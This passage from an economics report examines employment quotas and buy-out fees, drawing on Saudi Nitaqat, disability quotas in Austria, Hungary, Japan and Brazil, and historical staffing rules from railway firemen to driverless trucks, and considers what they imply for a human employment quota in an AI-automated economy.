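In both models, a binding quota weakens the subsidy. Suppose the construction firm from earlier sections has 6 Saudis and 94 foreigners, just meets its 6% quota, and pays foreigners 1,000 riyals a month and Saudis 3,300. With a subsidy of 1,000 riyals per Saudi, a Saudi is still 1,300 riyals more expensive than a foreigner who can do the same work, so the firm has no reason to replace another foreigner. The subsidy cuts the firm's wage bill by about 5%, and the firm will hire more Saudis only if this saving leads it to expand. Much of the money pays for jobs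 that the quota had already secured.

Fees on foreign workers can even reduce Saudi employment. A fee of 100 riyals per foreign worker raises the same firm's labour costs by about 8%. If the firm shrinks in response, it needs fewer Saudis to meet its quota. Durand-Lasserve told Arab News, in *Research looks at boosting Saudi jobs in the private sector* (2021), that quotas may make such fees "detrimental" to Saudi employment.

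He also examined ways to pay for the subsidies. Charging fees on foreigners or cutting public jobs had modest effects on employment and required very large budget changes. Raising domestic energy prices and spending part of the proceeds on wage subsidies could reduce unemployment substantially. That would help citizens who found work, but all citizens would pay more for electricity and fuel.

The two models imply different welfare gains from the same job. Someone who had turned down private work at the going wage gains only the difference between the new wage and the lowest they would have accepted. Someone who had searched for months without an offer may gain most of a salary. Arab News cites a survey in which 93% of unemployed people said they would accept private work, which favours the second view. But more than three-quarters of the women and more than half of the men would do so only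 if the commute took an hour or less, so many who wanted work would not have accepted every job a quota might create.

### Who lost, and whose losses count

Foreign workers lost most, mainly through jobs that firms never offered them. Peck's central estimates are that existing firms had 63,000 more Saudi jobs and 934,000 fewer foreign ones by October 2012. With her estimates for new firms included, the figures are 93,000 more and 862,000 fewer. If each job paid the median for its group, with Saudis earning 3.3 times as much as foreigners, foreigners lost about 4.5 times as much in wages as Saudis gained at existing firms, or 2.8 times with new firms included. This comparison is rough because the foreign estimate is very uncertain, most of the new Saudi workers earned less than the median, and foreigners without a Saudi visa would have earned something elsewhere. Some foreigners also benefited,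 because those at penalised firms could change employer without permission.

A government may reasonably give its own citizens priority. But even if only Saudis' welfare counts, the missing foreign workers matter, because their work would have produced profits for Saudi owners and cheaper goods for Saudi customers. Owners also faced higher wage bills, and some lost their firms. Relatively few citizens can have lost jobs when those firms closed, since the extra closures were concentrated among firms that had employed no Saudis.

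The government collected fees on foreigners but paid for wage support. Whether citizens were better off overall depends mostly on amounts that nobody has measured, especially lost profits, higher prices and the value of a job to someone who previously had none. Young Saudis and women looking for work were the most likely to gain, and owners of small firms that depended on foreign labour were the most likely to lose.

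A human employment quota would have no equivalent of the wages foreign workers lost under the Saudi quotas, because software doesn't earn wages. Applying the Saudi balance of gains and losses directly to AI would therefore overstate that cost, although owners and customers would still pay for the quota.

### Fifteen years of tightening

The government has revised Nitaqat repeatedly, almost always to make it stricter. In 2014 it extended the scheme to firms with fewer than ten employees, requiring each to hire at least one Saudi. In 2016 it announced a more elaborate score that would also have rewarded firms for employing women, paying Saudis well and keeping them longer, but it abandoned that plan and raised the ordinary quotas instead in September 2017. It also reserved some retail trades entirely for Saudis, as it had tried to do with other trades before 2011.

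The current phase runs from April 2026 to 2028, with a target of 340,000 more private-sector jobs for Saudis. *Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat 2026 Update* (Interesse, 2026) explains that the ministry raised most quotas and abolished the Yellow band, so firms just below their quota now face the full Red penalties. A Saudi must earn at least 4,000 riyals a month to count in full and must have a contract on the government's online platform. Firms must also meet separate quotas for particular professions. The quota for accounting is 40%, rising to 70% by October 2028, so a company whose staff is 30% Saudi breaks the rules if only two of its eight accountants are Saudi.

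In the same month the ministry reserved another 69 administrative occupations wholly for Saudis, including data entry, secretarial work and translation. AI can already do much of this work. Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* warns that AI will most affect junior and mid-level office jobs, the jobs new Saudi workers are training for. A rule that every translator must be Saudi does not require a firm to employ any translators, so firms can still replace them with software.

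Supporters can cite the policy's survival as evidence that it works, but a policy can also survive because ending it would hurt the people who benefit from it. Jadwa Investment says the previous phase helped add about 353,000 Saudis to the private sector in three years, and the government has twice passed its targets, for unemployment and for women's participation. These are comparisons over time during a boom, so economic growth could explain some of the gains. Saudis whose wages depend on the quotas have a clear interest in keeping them, and the ministry judges its own success largely by the Saudi share of the workforce. There is no direct evidence of how much either of these incentives has influenced the government's decisions.

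The pay gap better supports the second explanation. Hertog (2014), in *Arab Gulf States*, attributes the low number of Gulf citizens in private jobs mainly to differences in pay and labour rights between citizens and migrants, which quotas do not address directly. Nitaqat's pay threshold widened the pay gap among the lowest-paid workers. After 2013, the lowest-paid tenth of Saudis cost firms more than seven times as much as the lowest-paid tenth of foreigners.

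Between 2014 and 2015, firms well above their quota moved down towards the minimum, which suggests that experience had not persuaded many employers that Saudis were worth the extra cost. The quotas probably did put more Saudis to work, and the increase in women's hiring may last. For many other jobs, employers seem to have needed the quota to keep employing Saudis. The government could find out how many jobs depend on the quota by suspending it in a few occupations and seeing whether firms kept their Saudi staff.

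## Quotas that let firms pay instead of hiring

Many quotas let firms pay a buy-out fee for each place they leave unfilled. The fee caps the cost of the quota, and for firms that choose to pay, the quota becomes a tax. Under Nitaqat, by contrast, a firm below its quota lost access to visas and could not simply pay to get it back.

In the invented industry, people cost $40 per unit of work, AI costs $4 and the quota is 30%. A firm that complies spends $148 on ten units. If it uses only AI, it spends $40 and owes the fee on the three units that people were required to do. With a $20 fee the total is $100, so the firm pays the fee and employs nobody. With a $45 fee the total is $175, so it hires. The options cost the same at a fee of $36, which is the quota's shadow price.

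A $20 fee therefore protects no jobs in this industry. Firms pay $60 for every ten units of work, which amounts to a $6 tax on each unit of AI. The same fee would have protected jobs when AI cost $30, because a person then cost only $10 more. Once AI fell below $20, firms would have switched from hiring to paying. A legislature could try to prevent this by setting the fee at the full wage of $40, since a person can't cost over $40 more than AI, however cheap AI becomes. Hungary set its fee above the cost of the cheapest worker, but most firms still paid it.

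### What fees did for disability quotas

The best evidence on buy-out fees comes from disability quotas. These quotas usually apply only to firms above a certain size, so researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with similar firms just below it.

Austria requires firms to employ one disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers or pay a fee, so the obligation starts when a firm has 25 non-disabled workers. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013) found that the fee led firms at this threshold to employ about one extra disabled worker for every 25 firms, an increase of 12%.

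The fee was low, at about €206 a month in 2006, or 6.3% of an average salary. A higher fee could not have filled the quota either. *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?* (Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2009), an earlier draft of the study, reports that registered disabled people made up about 2% of employment in 1999, while the quota required 4%. Firms also responded slowly. Among growing firms that crossed the threshold, 1 in 170 met the obligation in the first month and 1 in 33 after two years.

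Hungary's fee was far higher. Firms with 20 or more employees had to fill 5% of their posts with disabled people, and in January 2010 the government raised the annual charge for each missing worker from 174,000 forints (about $840) to 964,000 ($4,635). A half-time employee on the minimum wage counted as one worker toward the quota and cost less than 60% of the new charge, so on wages alone a firm could save money by hiring a disabled person even if they did no work.

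*The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota* (Krekó and Telegdy, 2022) compared firms on either side of the 20-employee threshold and found no difference in the number of disabled staff in 2008. After the increase, firms above the threshold employed 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.08 at firms just below it. When the government moved the threshold to 25 employees in 2012, the difference disappeared at 20 and appeared at 25, which is strong evidence that the quota caused it.

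Krekó and Telegdy estimate that 1,152 firms, about 12% of those with 15 to 25 employees, stayed below 20 employees to avoid the quota. Firms with no disabled employees were more likely to do this, so the firms left above the threshold were more willing to hire disabled people, which exaggerates the effect of the fee. To correct for this, they simulated moving the same number of firms back above the threshold. The effect fell to about 0.16 extra workers per firm, which they treat as a lower bound.

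Most Hungarian firms paid the fee instead of hiring enough disabled workers to meet the quota. Full compliance would have required about 74,000 disabled workers, but firms employed fewer than 19,500, leaving roughly 74% of the places unfilled. Revenue from the fee rose from 0.06% of GDP in 2009 to 0.24% in 2011, when it was about an eighth of corporate tax revenue.

Krekó and Telegdy explain this with a simple condition. A firm hires if

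w + k ≤ v + T

where w is the worker's wage, k is the yearly cost of finding the person and adapting the workplace, v is the value of what they produce, and T is the fee. An idle half-time worker on the minimum wage has a v of zero and a w of about 0.59T. A firm that could hire on those terms would pay the fee only if k came to more than about $1,900 a year, or if it expected an idle colleague to demoralise everyone else.

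Search costs probably explain much of the gap, because relatively few disabled Hungarians were available for work. In counties where disabled people made up a large share of the population, the fee added 0.41 disabled workers per firm, compared with 0.18 elsewhere. The fee also added more workers at low-wage firms (0.39) than at high-wage ones (0.16), where the same sum is a smaller part of the payroll. Lalive and colleagues found the same pattern in Austria.

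In Japan, a firm pays 50,000 yen a month for each disabled worker it falls short of the quota, and firms that exceed the quota receive a smaller sum for each extra worker. Firms that pay still have a duty to hire, and officials press the worst performers and can publish their names. In 2015 the government extended the fee from firms with more than 200 employees to those with more than 100. Matsumoto reports in *Disability Employment Making Progress at SMEs* that firms near the new threshold, which the quota required to employ two disabled workers, took on 0.2 to 0.3 more on average. The effect weakened within about seven years, and there was no clear evidence that the payments for exceeding the quota led to more hiring.

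Only 46% of Japanese companies met their quota for disabled workers in June 2025. Yet disabled workers made up 2.41% of employment, close to the required 2.5%, because some firms employed more than they had to. The share of companies that comply can therefore make a quota look less effective than it is.

### Who was hired and what it cost employers

A fee can raise the number of disabled employees without giving anyone a new job. In Austria, according to the 2009 draft, about 50% of the extra posts belonged to people who already worked for the firm when they gained official disabled status. Another 42% belonged to people who worked elsewhere at that time, and only 8% to people who had no job. Some in the first group may have kept a job they would otherwise have lost. In *Disability Employment Quotas*, Duryea, Martínez A and Smith tested the effect of sending firms in Chile information about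 the quota. The number of disabled employees rose, mostly because firms reclassified people who already worked for them.

Brazil's quota led firms to hire more people from outside. It requires firms with more than 100 employees to fill 2% of posts with disabled people, rising to 5% for firms with more than 1,000. Inspectors give a firm that falls short a grace period, then fine it between 2.35 and 235 monthly minimum wages for each missing worker. The fine is a penalty for breaking the law rather than a fee for opting out, but it puts a price on unfilled posts in much the same way.

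In an interview, *The Effects of Disability Hiring Quotas* (Szerman and Phillips, 2024), the London School of Economics economist Christiane Szerman describes her study of this quota. After a reform in the early 2000s, disabled people's employment and earnings rose more in areas with many large employers close to an inspection office than in areas less exposed to enforcement. Most of those hired had not been working. She also compared firms slightly above and below 100 employees before and after inspections, and found that firms mostly hired people with milder disabilities into low-paid jobs. She found no evidence of lower profits or of job losses among other workers.

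de Souza (2023), in *Employment and Welfare Effects of the Quota for Disabled Workers in Brazil*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the costs. In the 2025 revision of this Chicago Fed working paper, enforcement increased disabled hiring but made firms smaller and reduced wages. Employment of non-disabled workers fell, and so did total welfare in de Souza's model. The studies agree that enforcement creates jobs for disabled people, but not on who pays for them.

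Brazil tightened enforcement again in 2012. Gagete-Miranda (2025), in *Enforcement spillovers under different networks*, found that most people hired as a result came from outside formal employment, though firms hired some away from each other. *Diversity and/or Inclusion?* reports that disabled workers' jobs became more stable after this change, but wage gaps widened and their careers progressed more slowly.

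The most detailed evidence on firms' performance comes from Japan. In *Revisiting Disability Employment and Firm Productivity in Japan*, Matsumoto, Okumura and colleagues (2024) linked official staffing records to the accounts of firms with more than 200 employees between 2013 and 2019. Firms with more disabled workers had lower sales and profits per employee. But within the same firm over time, changes in the number of disabled workers mostly had no statistically significant effect on sales, profits or productivity.

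The paper originally found no effect, but its 2025 revision, *Disability Employment and Firm Productivity*, reports modest profit gains at manufacturers with 200 to 1,000 employees, though none from hiring a first disabled worker. The change suggests that the estimates depend on the method. Both versions are evidence that these hires did not seriously harm firms.

### Fees in the Gulf

In *Arab Gulf States*, Hertog argues that governments should change the relative cost of citizens and foreigners instead of setting how many citizens each firm must employ. A quota leaves the gaps in pay and labour rights between the two groups in place, so firms still have a reason to evade it. It also costs some firms far more than others. Fees on foreign workers and subsidies for citizens' wages would narrow the cost gap and let each firm decide where citizens are worth hiring.

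Bahrain came closest to trying this. From 1995 it required new companies to start with 20% citizens and add five percentage points a year until they reached 50%. In a reform that began in 2007, the government planned to abolish these quotas and charge employers 600 dinars for each foreign worker's two-year visa, plus 75 dinars a month. Bahrainis cost employers 200 to 400 dinars a month more than foreigners, and the planned fees, which came to 100 dinars a month, would have covered between a quarter and half of that gap. After employers protested, the government charged 200 dinars for the visa and 10 a month. This came to about 18 dinars a month, less than a tenth of the gap.

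The government lowered the quotas but did not abolish them. Private employment of Bahrainis rose substantially between 2008 and 2009 and then followed no clear trend. In 2011, after political unrest, the government suspended the monthly fee and announced 20,000 public jobs, which drew citizens away from private firms. In 2013 it restored only part of the fee. Bahrain therefore never properly tested Hertog's proposal, but its experience did show that employers will fight hard against a fee high enough to have an effect.

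Those fees applied to every foreign worker, whether or not the employer met its quota. Bahrain later added a real buy-out by letting employers pay extra for work permits outside the quota. If the quota is 20%, each Bahraini entitles a firm to four foreigners, so a firm that replaces one foreigner with a Bahraini needs five fewer permits outside the quota. The extra charge would have to exceed 40 dinars a month per permit for the savings to outweigh even the smallest wage gap of 200 dinars.

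As of 2026, the United Arab Emirates charges firms 10,000 dirhams a month for each citizen they are short of their quota. This is 167% of an Emirati's minimum salary, almost the same ratio as in Hungary. Hertog estimated in 2014 that no more than 20,000 Emiratis worked in the private sector. At that time the country had no such charge, and although it had quotas for a few industries, it had stopped applying them outside banking. By July 2026, more than 190,000 Emiratis worked in the private sector. The charge does not explain all of this growth, because the state also supports Emiratis' wages and some of the jobs exist only on paper. Still, such large growth is hard to reconcile with the view that quotas achieve little.

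Fees and subsidies on their own have had mixed results. When Saudi Arabia raised its fees on foreign workers from 2017, millions of foreigners left but few Saudis took their place. Kuwait has paid a wage supplement to citizens in private jobs since 2001, and the number of citizens in those jobs had grown about fivefold by 2011. But Kuwait also had quotas, and Hertog reports that some people claimed the supplement for jobs that existed only on paper. Szerman says earlier research found wage subsidies for disabled workers very ineffective, because employers who don't want to hire these workers never claim the money.

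Hertog was probably right that a quota works poorly when firms can ignore it at no extra cost. The Emirati figures suggest that a quota can work much better when the charge for missing it is high enough, so governments may not have to choose between quotas and charges.

### Setting the fee

A fee can create jobs, raise money or encourage fraud, depending on how it compares with a firm's other options. Firms pay the fee if it is less than the extra cost of a real worker, and otherwise hire, provided they can find people and have no cheaper way to fill the quota. As Matsumoto says of disability quotas, firms pay the fines when enforcement is lax and comply only superficially when it is too strict.

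In the invented industry, an hour falsely registered as human work is worth 0.7 times the fee to the firm, or $14 when the fee is $20. Its value peaks at $25.20 when the fee reaches $36, because at higher fees the firm could hire real people instead. Faking hours is therefore most profitable at the fee that gets firms to hire, so a government that raises its fee also needs more inspectors.

A flat fee also protects low-paid jobs first. Suppose AI can do an hour of either data entry or accounting for $4. With a $20 hourly fee, a firm would keep a data-entry clerk who costs $18 an hour, but not an accountant who costs $60. That would suit a government that mainly wanted to protect low earners, but not one that wanted to preserve professional skills. A fee equal to the usual wage in each occupation would protect both jobs. The law would then have to specify which occupation each unfilled place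 belonged to, and firms would presumably choose the one with the lowest fee if they could.

Hungarian firms avoided the quota by staying below its threshold of 20 employees, and a company that runs on AI could do the same without limiting its growth. A threshold based on sales would be harder to avoid.

Governments also have to decide how to spend the fees. Austria spends them on wage subsidies and workplace adaptations at firms that employ disabled people, and Japan pays part of them to firms that exceed their quota. Since the Japanese payments had no clear effect on hiring, a government that collected fees from automated firms might do more good by spending the money directly on displaced workers.

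### Small quotas and large ones

Disability quotas mostly cover between 1% and 5% of a workforce. If the workers hired under a quota produced nothing, a firm would need about 2% more staff to do the same work under a 2% quota, and 43% more under a 30% quota. The Japanese finding that disabled workers did not noticeably affect profits is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a quota as large as 30%. Szerman warns that larger disability quotas could distort how firms produce.

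Disability quotas also work partly by overcoming prejudice. In a survey experiment, Szerman described the same job applicant to Brazilian employers, sometimes with a disability that would not affect the work. Employers were 22% less likely to be interested when the applicant had the disability. When prejudice keeps out productive people, a quota can make firms hire them at little or no cost to themselves. But a firm that replaces its accountants with software has usually compared what each costs and produces, so there is no mistake like prejudice for a quota to correct.

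In other ways, a human employment quota would be easier to fill. Austria had too few registered disabled people to fill its quota, and Hungarian firms struggled to find suitable ones, but any person could count towards a human quota. If AI had put many people out of work, firms would have plenty of applicants. The share of firms that paid instead of hiring would therefore probably be lower than in Hungary, except in trades where few people still have the skills or where firms have no offices or managers for human staff.

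Firms could not raise their numbers by reclassifying existing employees, as firms in Chile did, because every employee would already count. But they could move a contractor's cleaners or call-centre staff onto their own payroll. If the contractor was too small for the quota to cover, the official count of human jobs would rise even though the same people were doing the same work.

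## Rules that kept people working alongside machines

Nationality and disability quotas affect which people a firm employs. Other rules have made firms employ people for work that a machine could do, which is closer to what a human employment quota would require. Some were staffing rules, such as a minimum crew for each train. Others were reservations, such as an Indian law that allows only handloom weavers to make certain cloth. Several lasted for decades after the machine arrived, but researchers have studied few of them carefully, so the evidence is often clearer on how a rule ended than on how many jobs it kept.

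### Firemen on diesel locomotives

In the early twentieth century, about twenty American states passed "full-crew" laws that set a minimum crew for each train. Arkansas's 1907 law required six people on a freight train of 25 cars or more: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. It exempted lines shorter than 50 miles. Brakemen had once climbed along the roofs of the cars to turn the brakes by hand. Air brakes had taken over much of that work, but the law explicitly applied whether or not a train had air brakes or automatic couplers.

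The states justified these laws as safety measures, and railways repeatedly asked the courts to strike them down. The US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's rules in 1911, 1916 and 1931. In 1968 it reversed a lower court that had found the extra men unnecessary for safety and too expensive. The justices held that the evidence on safety conflicted and that the legislature should weigh it. They also doubted that a court should balance the railways' costs against deaths and injuries.

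Diesel locomotives removed the fireman's main task, tending the boiler. The firemen's union protected the job through a 1937 national agreement that required a fireman on every diesel above a certain weight. The union argued that he served as a second lookout, checked the engines and could take over if the engineer fell ill. Railway managers called this featherbedding, meaning pay for unneeded work. In 1959 the head of their trade association, speaking for one side of a labour dispute, said all such practices cost $500 million a year.

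In 1958, a Canadian royal commission concluded that the Canadian Pacific Railway did not need firemen on freight and yard diesels, and the railway phased out the job as firemen left or retired. An American presidential commission reached a similar conclusion in 1962, when about 40,000 firemen worked in freight and yard service, but the unions rejected it. To prevent a national strike, Congress imposed arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let railways abolish about 90% of these jobs.

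Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they left or retired. Those with less were offered other work or severance pay, depending on their length of service. Roughly 18,000 posts disappeared during the award's two years. The dispute then resumed and lasted until 1972, when the two sides agreed to phase out most of the remaining posts as people left. By then, firemen had worked on diesels for 35 years.

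The Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the arbitration had not overridden the state laws, so a railway with the arbitrators' permission to drop a fireman could still need one while the train was in Arkansas. Most of these laws ended through political decisions, such as the 1966 referendum in which Washington's voters repealed theirs.

The rules protected jobs on each train but did not stop railways from running fewer trains. Employment at the large American railways fell from about 1.35 million in 1947 to about 780,000 in 1960, while the firemen's agreement was fully in force. Many of those losses were among workers the agreement did not cover, such as the mechanics who had maintained steam engines. Railways also lost traffic to lorries, cars and aircraft, which did not have to carry firemen. Higher crew costs must have added to the loss of traffic, but nobody has established by how much.

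Bitzan and Keeler (2003), in *Productivity Growth and Some of Its Determinants in the Deregulated U.S. Railroad Industry*, provide a better estimate for the changes that followed. They found that removing the caboose (the car at the end of a freight train where part of the crew rode) and the crew members who worked there had cut a typical large railway's costs by 5% to 8% by 1997. That saving matters to an industry that competes with lorries for freight, but it is much smaller than the cost of the 30% quota in the invented industry.

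Most American freight trains now carry an engineer and a conductor. In 2013, a runaway oil train with a single operator killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US safety regulator, then began work on a rule to keep two-person crews. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but conceded that it had no reliable statistics showing that one-person crews were less safe. Under the first Trump administration, it withdrew the proposal in 2019 and declared that states could not set minimums either. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021.

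The regulator's final rule, issued in April 2024, requires a second crew member on most trains, with exceptions for some existing one-person operations and a procedure for approving new ones. The large railways already used two people under their union agreements, so the rule mainly prevented future cuts and added few jobs. Railway companies asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, and the case was still open at the start of 2025. Even if the court upholds the rule, a later administration can amend or withdraw it without going to Congress.

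### Musicians and the record player

Sound films put most of America's roughly 20,000 cinema musicians out of work within a few years of 1927. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, tried to prevent records from replacing musicians on the radio too. After it threatened to strike in 1937, stations affiliated with the networks agreed to spend minimum sums on staff musicians. The agreement resembled a human employment quota, but it set a minimum level of spending rather than a minimum number of musicians. It took effect in 1938 and lapsed in 1940.

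Some local branches went further. As recordings replaced live musicians, the Chicago branch had its members hired to place records on the turntable. James Petrillo, who led that branch and from 1940 the national union, also pressed radio stations to hire more musicians than they wanted.

Congress responded with the Lea Act of 1946. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to force a broadcaster to employ more people than it needed "to perform actual services". To test the law, Petrillo called a strike at WAAF, a small Chicago station that had refused to hire three more musicians, and the government prosecuted him.

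Petrillo's lawyers argued that the act was too vague because nobody could know in advance how many employees a station needed. The trial judge agreed, but in *United States v. Petrillo* (1947) the Supreme Court held that the wording was clear enough and sent the case back for trial. This first major prosecution under the act failed in January 1948, when the judge acquitted Petrillo because the government had not proved he knew the station didn't need the musicians. Congress repealed the act in 1980.

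Congress passed a broader ban on featherbedding in 1947, but it was weak for a related reason. It only forbade unions to demand pay for work that nobody did. Under a long-standing practice called "bogus", newspaper printers set type for advertisements that had arrived ready to print, then threw the type away. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that this was lawful because the printers did the work. On the same day it allowed a musicians' union to demand that a theatre in Akron, Ohio, hire a local orchestra whenever a touring band played there. The union was offering to perform, so the Court left the two sides to bargain over whether the theatre would hire the orchestra.

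These rulings show a gap in the usual defences against paper employees. An inspector can check whether a person comes to work and does something, but proving that the work is useless is much harder. A firm with a quota to fill could therefore give its surplus staff the modern equivalent of bogus type.

The American union eventually gained more from a levy on records than from its staffing demands. Its members stopped making recordings in August 1942, and the ban lasted more than two years at the largest companies. It ended when the record companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each disc into a union fund, which hired musicians for free public concerts. Radio stations could still play as many records as they liked, but record sales now paid for some live work that the market would not have supported. After Congress restricted funds run by unions, a second strike in 1948 led to a similar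 fund under an independent trustee. This fund, the Music Performance Trust Fund, still pays for concerts.

British musicians relied for much longer on a limit on "needle time", the number of hours that broadcasters could play records. Record companies controlled the right to broadcast their discs and set the limit under agreements with the Musicians' Union. The stated aim was to keep musicians employed. When Britain's first commercial music stations opened in 1973, they could play records for only nine hours a day.

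The BBC filled the remaining hours with its own orchestras, dance bands playing covers of current hits, and sessions recorded in its studios. Some of this was the work the union had hoped for, and the BBC sessions by the Beatles and others have lasting value. But many listeners wanted the original records. From 1964, stations broadcasting from ships off the coast, where the agreements did not apply, played them all day. In 1967, Parliament made it illegal to supply or work for these ships, and the BBC opened a pop station, Radio 1, which still had to ration its records.

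Needle time ended after the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, Britain's competition authority, condemned it in 1988. No good estimate exists of how many jobs it had preserved. It lasted for decades because a few organisations controlled nearly all the records and legal transmitters.

### India's reserved products

India reserved products on a far larger scale, with jobs as an explicit aim. From 1967 it allowed only small firms to start making certain manufactured goods. The list began with 47 products and grew to more than 800, including clothing, toys, shoes, pickles and many plastic and chemical goods. The government hoped small workshops would use more labour than large factories.

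The law defined a small firm by the value of its plant and machinery. For much of the 2000s the limit was 10 million rupees, or a little over $200,000. Large firms that already made a reserved product could keep making it, but the government capped their output. Other large firms could enter only if they exported much of what they made.

By the late 1990s the policy had become hard to defend. India was opening its market to imports, so a large foreign factory could sell Indians a toy that a large Indian factory was barred from making. The government began removing products from the list in 1997, moved rapidly after 2002 and removed the last 20 in 2015.

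Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In with the Big, Out with the Small*, used this gradual removal to measure how the reservations had affected employment. Because the government released products in different years, they could compare factories whose product had just lost its protection with factories whose product was still protected. They also compared districts where many people worked in industries that the government later opened to large firms with districts where few did. If the reservations had protected jobs overall, employment should have grown more slowly in the districts that lost more protection.

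Employment and wages grew faster there between 2000 and 2007. New factories, and established ones that the size limit had held back, expanded by more than the small established factories shrank. Martin and colleagues conclude that reserving products for small firms had not been a successful way to create jobs.

This is probably the best evidence on removing any of the rules in this section, but its main data cover registered factories, so it is weaker evidence about workshops in people's homes. The comparison between districts also cannot show whether national employment rose, since more exposed districts may have drawn investment away from the others. The owners and workers of the small factories that shrank lost out, regardless of what happened to total employment.

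The findings do not apply directly to a human employment quota, because a firm's size is only a rough proxy for human labour. Suppose a small workshop has 10 million rupees of machinery and 50 workers, or 200,000 rupees per worker, while a large factory has 100 million rupees of machinery and 1,000 workers, or 100,000 rupees per worker. A rule that favours the workshop favours the more automated producer. The Indian ceiling limited the machinery in each firm rather than the machinery per worker, and an owner could respond by opening a second firm or by staying too small to hire. The mismatch would be worse with AI, because a company with two employees that rents all its software owns almost no machinery, and the Indian law would have classed it as small.

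The reservation for handlooms is a closer parallel, because it bans the machine itself. A 1985 act lets the government list textiles that nobody may weave on a power loom. The first list had 22 items, including some kinds of sari, towel and blanket. Mill and power-loom owners challenged the act, but India's Supreme Court upheld it in 1993 as a legitimate way to protect weavers' livelihoods. The government later cut the list to 11 items, and the act remains in force.

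Handloom work still declined, from about 6.5 million weavers and related workers in 1995–96 to 3.5 million in 2019–20, according to India's official censuses. Some of the difference is due to changes in how the censuses counted people. The act may have slowed the decline, but the figures can't be used to tell how many weavers there would have been without it. About two-thirds of the weaving households in the later census earned less than 5,000 rupees (roughly $70) a month, which would explain why many weavers' children chose other work.

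Evasion also weakened the reservation. Power looms can make a close copy of handloom cloth at a fraction of the cost, and buyers in a market usually cannot tell the difference. Inspectors therefore have to catch the cloth while it is on the loom, in a very large number of small, scattered workshops. A rule that only people may write or translate a text would have the same problem, because the finished text does not reliably show how it was made.

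### Attendants at petrol pumps

New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. Both gave fire safety as a reason, and New Jersey's highest court upheld its ban on that ground. Oregon's legislature later listed more than a dozen justifications, from the needs of disabled drivers to the unemployment that self-service would cause among young people. Both states kept their bans even after self-service spread across the rest of the country without widespread fires, which greatly weakened the original argument.

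Bans on self-service gasoline seem to have cost drivers little on each visit. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market*, estimated that the bans raised prices by a few cents a gallon. At a station that sold 100,000 gallons a month, an extra four cents a gallon would have brought in $4,000. A full-time attendant on the federal minimum wage of that time earned about $890 a month, so the extra money could have paid four attendants. That is a plausible number for a busy station, but there seems to be no equally careful estimate of how many jobs the bans kept.

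Oregon gradually loosened its ban on self-service. It allowed self-service in rural counties from 2018, and in 2023 it let stations statewide convert up to half of their pumps. Stations in the more populated counties must still staff their other pumps and charge the same price at both kinds. New Jersey has kept its full ban. Drivers pay a few extra cents, which they hardly notice, for a service that many of them like. The work has to be done at the station, so the only way to avoid the rule is to buy fuel in another state.

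### A human operator in driverless trucks

California has argued for years over whether self-driving trucks must carry a person. The state banned heavy driverless vehicles about a decade before its current rules. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the ban partly to unions' objections to job losses and notes that no other state had one.

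California's legislature tried twice to require a human operator in self-driving trucks. The first bill would have required one for at least five years in vehicles above 10,000 pounds, from delivery vans to the largest lorries. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, saying that existing regulation was sufficient. Supporters, led by the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, argued that the bill would protect both safety and jobs (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). The head of the state's labour federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs (Fortune, 2023).

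Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, in 2024. According to CARB's *2024* summary, it would have required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to report on how the technology affected public safety and transport jobs. The report would have been due in 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later. Under such a bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, the DMV would then recommend whether to remove, change or keep the human operator, and the legislature would hold a hearing. Trucks could operate commercially without a person no sooner than a year after that, and only if the legislature and the governor expressly agreed.

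This procedure made the staffing rule provisional but hard to end. Even if the report had shown that driverless trucks were safer, the operators would have stayed until politicians, who would also have seen the report's findings on lost jobs, voted to remove them. In his veto message, Newsom objected that 35 other jurisdictions already allowed testing and pointed to regulations that the DMV was drafting.

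The DMV adopted those regulations on 28 April 2026 and lifted the ban. They require a safety driver in heavy trucks only during the first phase of testing. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test the trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 500,000 miles without one before it can apply to operate commercially. If each test truck covers 100,000 miles a year, five trucks would finish the first phase in a year and fifty in about five weeks.

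Some human work remains when vehicles drive themselves. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote drivers, who can steer a vehicle from elsewhere and need a special permit, from remote assistants, who help it without driving and need only an ordinary licence. These qualifications determine who may do the work, but the number of people needed depends on how many trucks one person may oversee.

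Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026 to have the regulations repealed. The complaint concerns procedure. State agencies must study the economic effects of any regulation with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and said the change was unlikely to eliminate jobs. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, and almost $576 million with indirect costs included.

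The union's larger figures measure what truck companies would spend on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians to enter California, not harm to drivers, and some of that spending would create jobs. The union also says driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the work of more than 200,000 drivers. That is roughly everyone employed in the state to drive the kind of truck these would replace, so it is an upper limit, not a forecast. The DMV's position that no jobs would be lost is no more believable over the long run, because not needing a driver is a large part of what makes the trucks worth buying.

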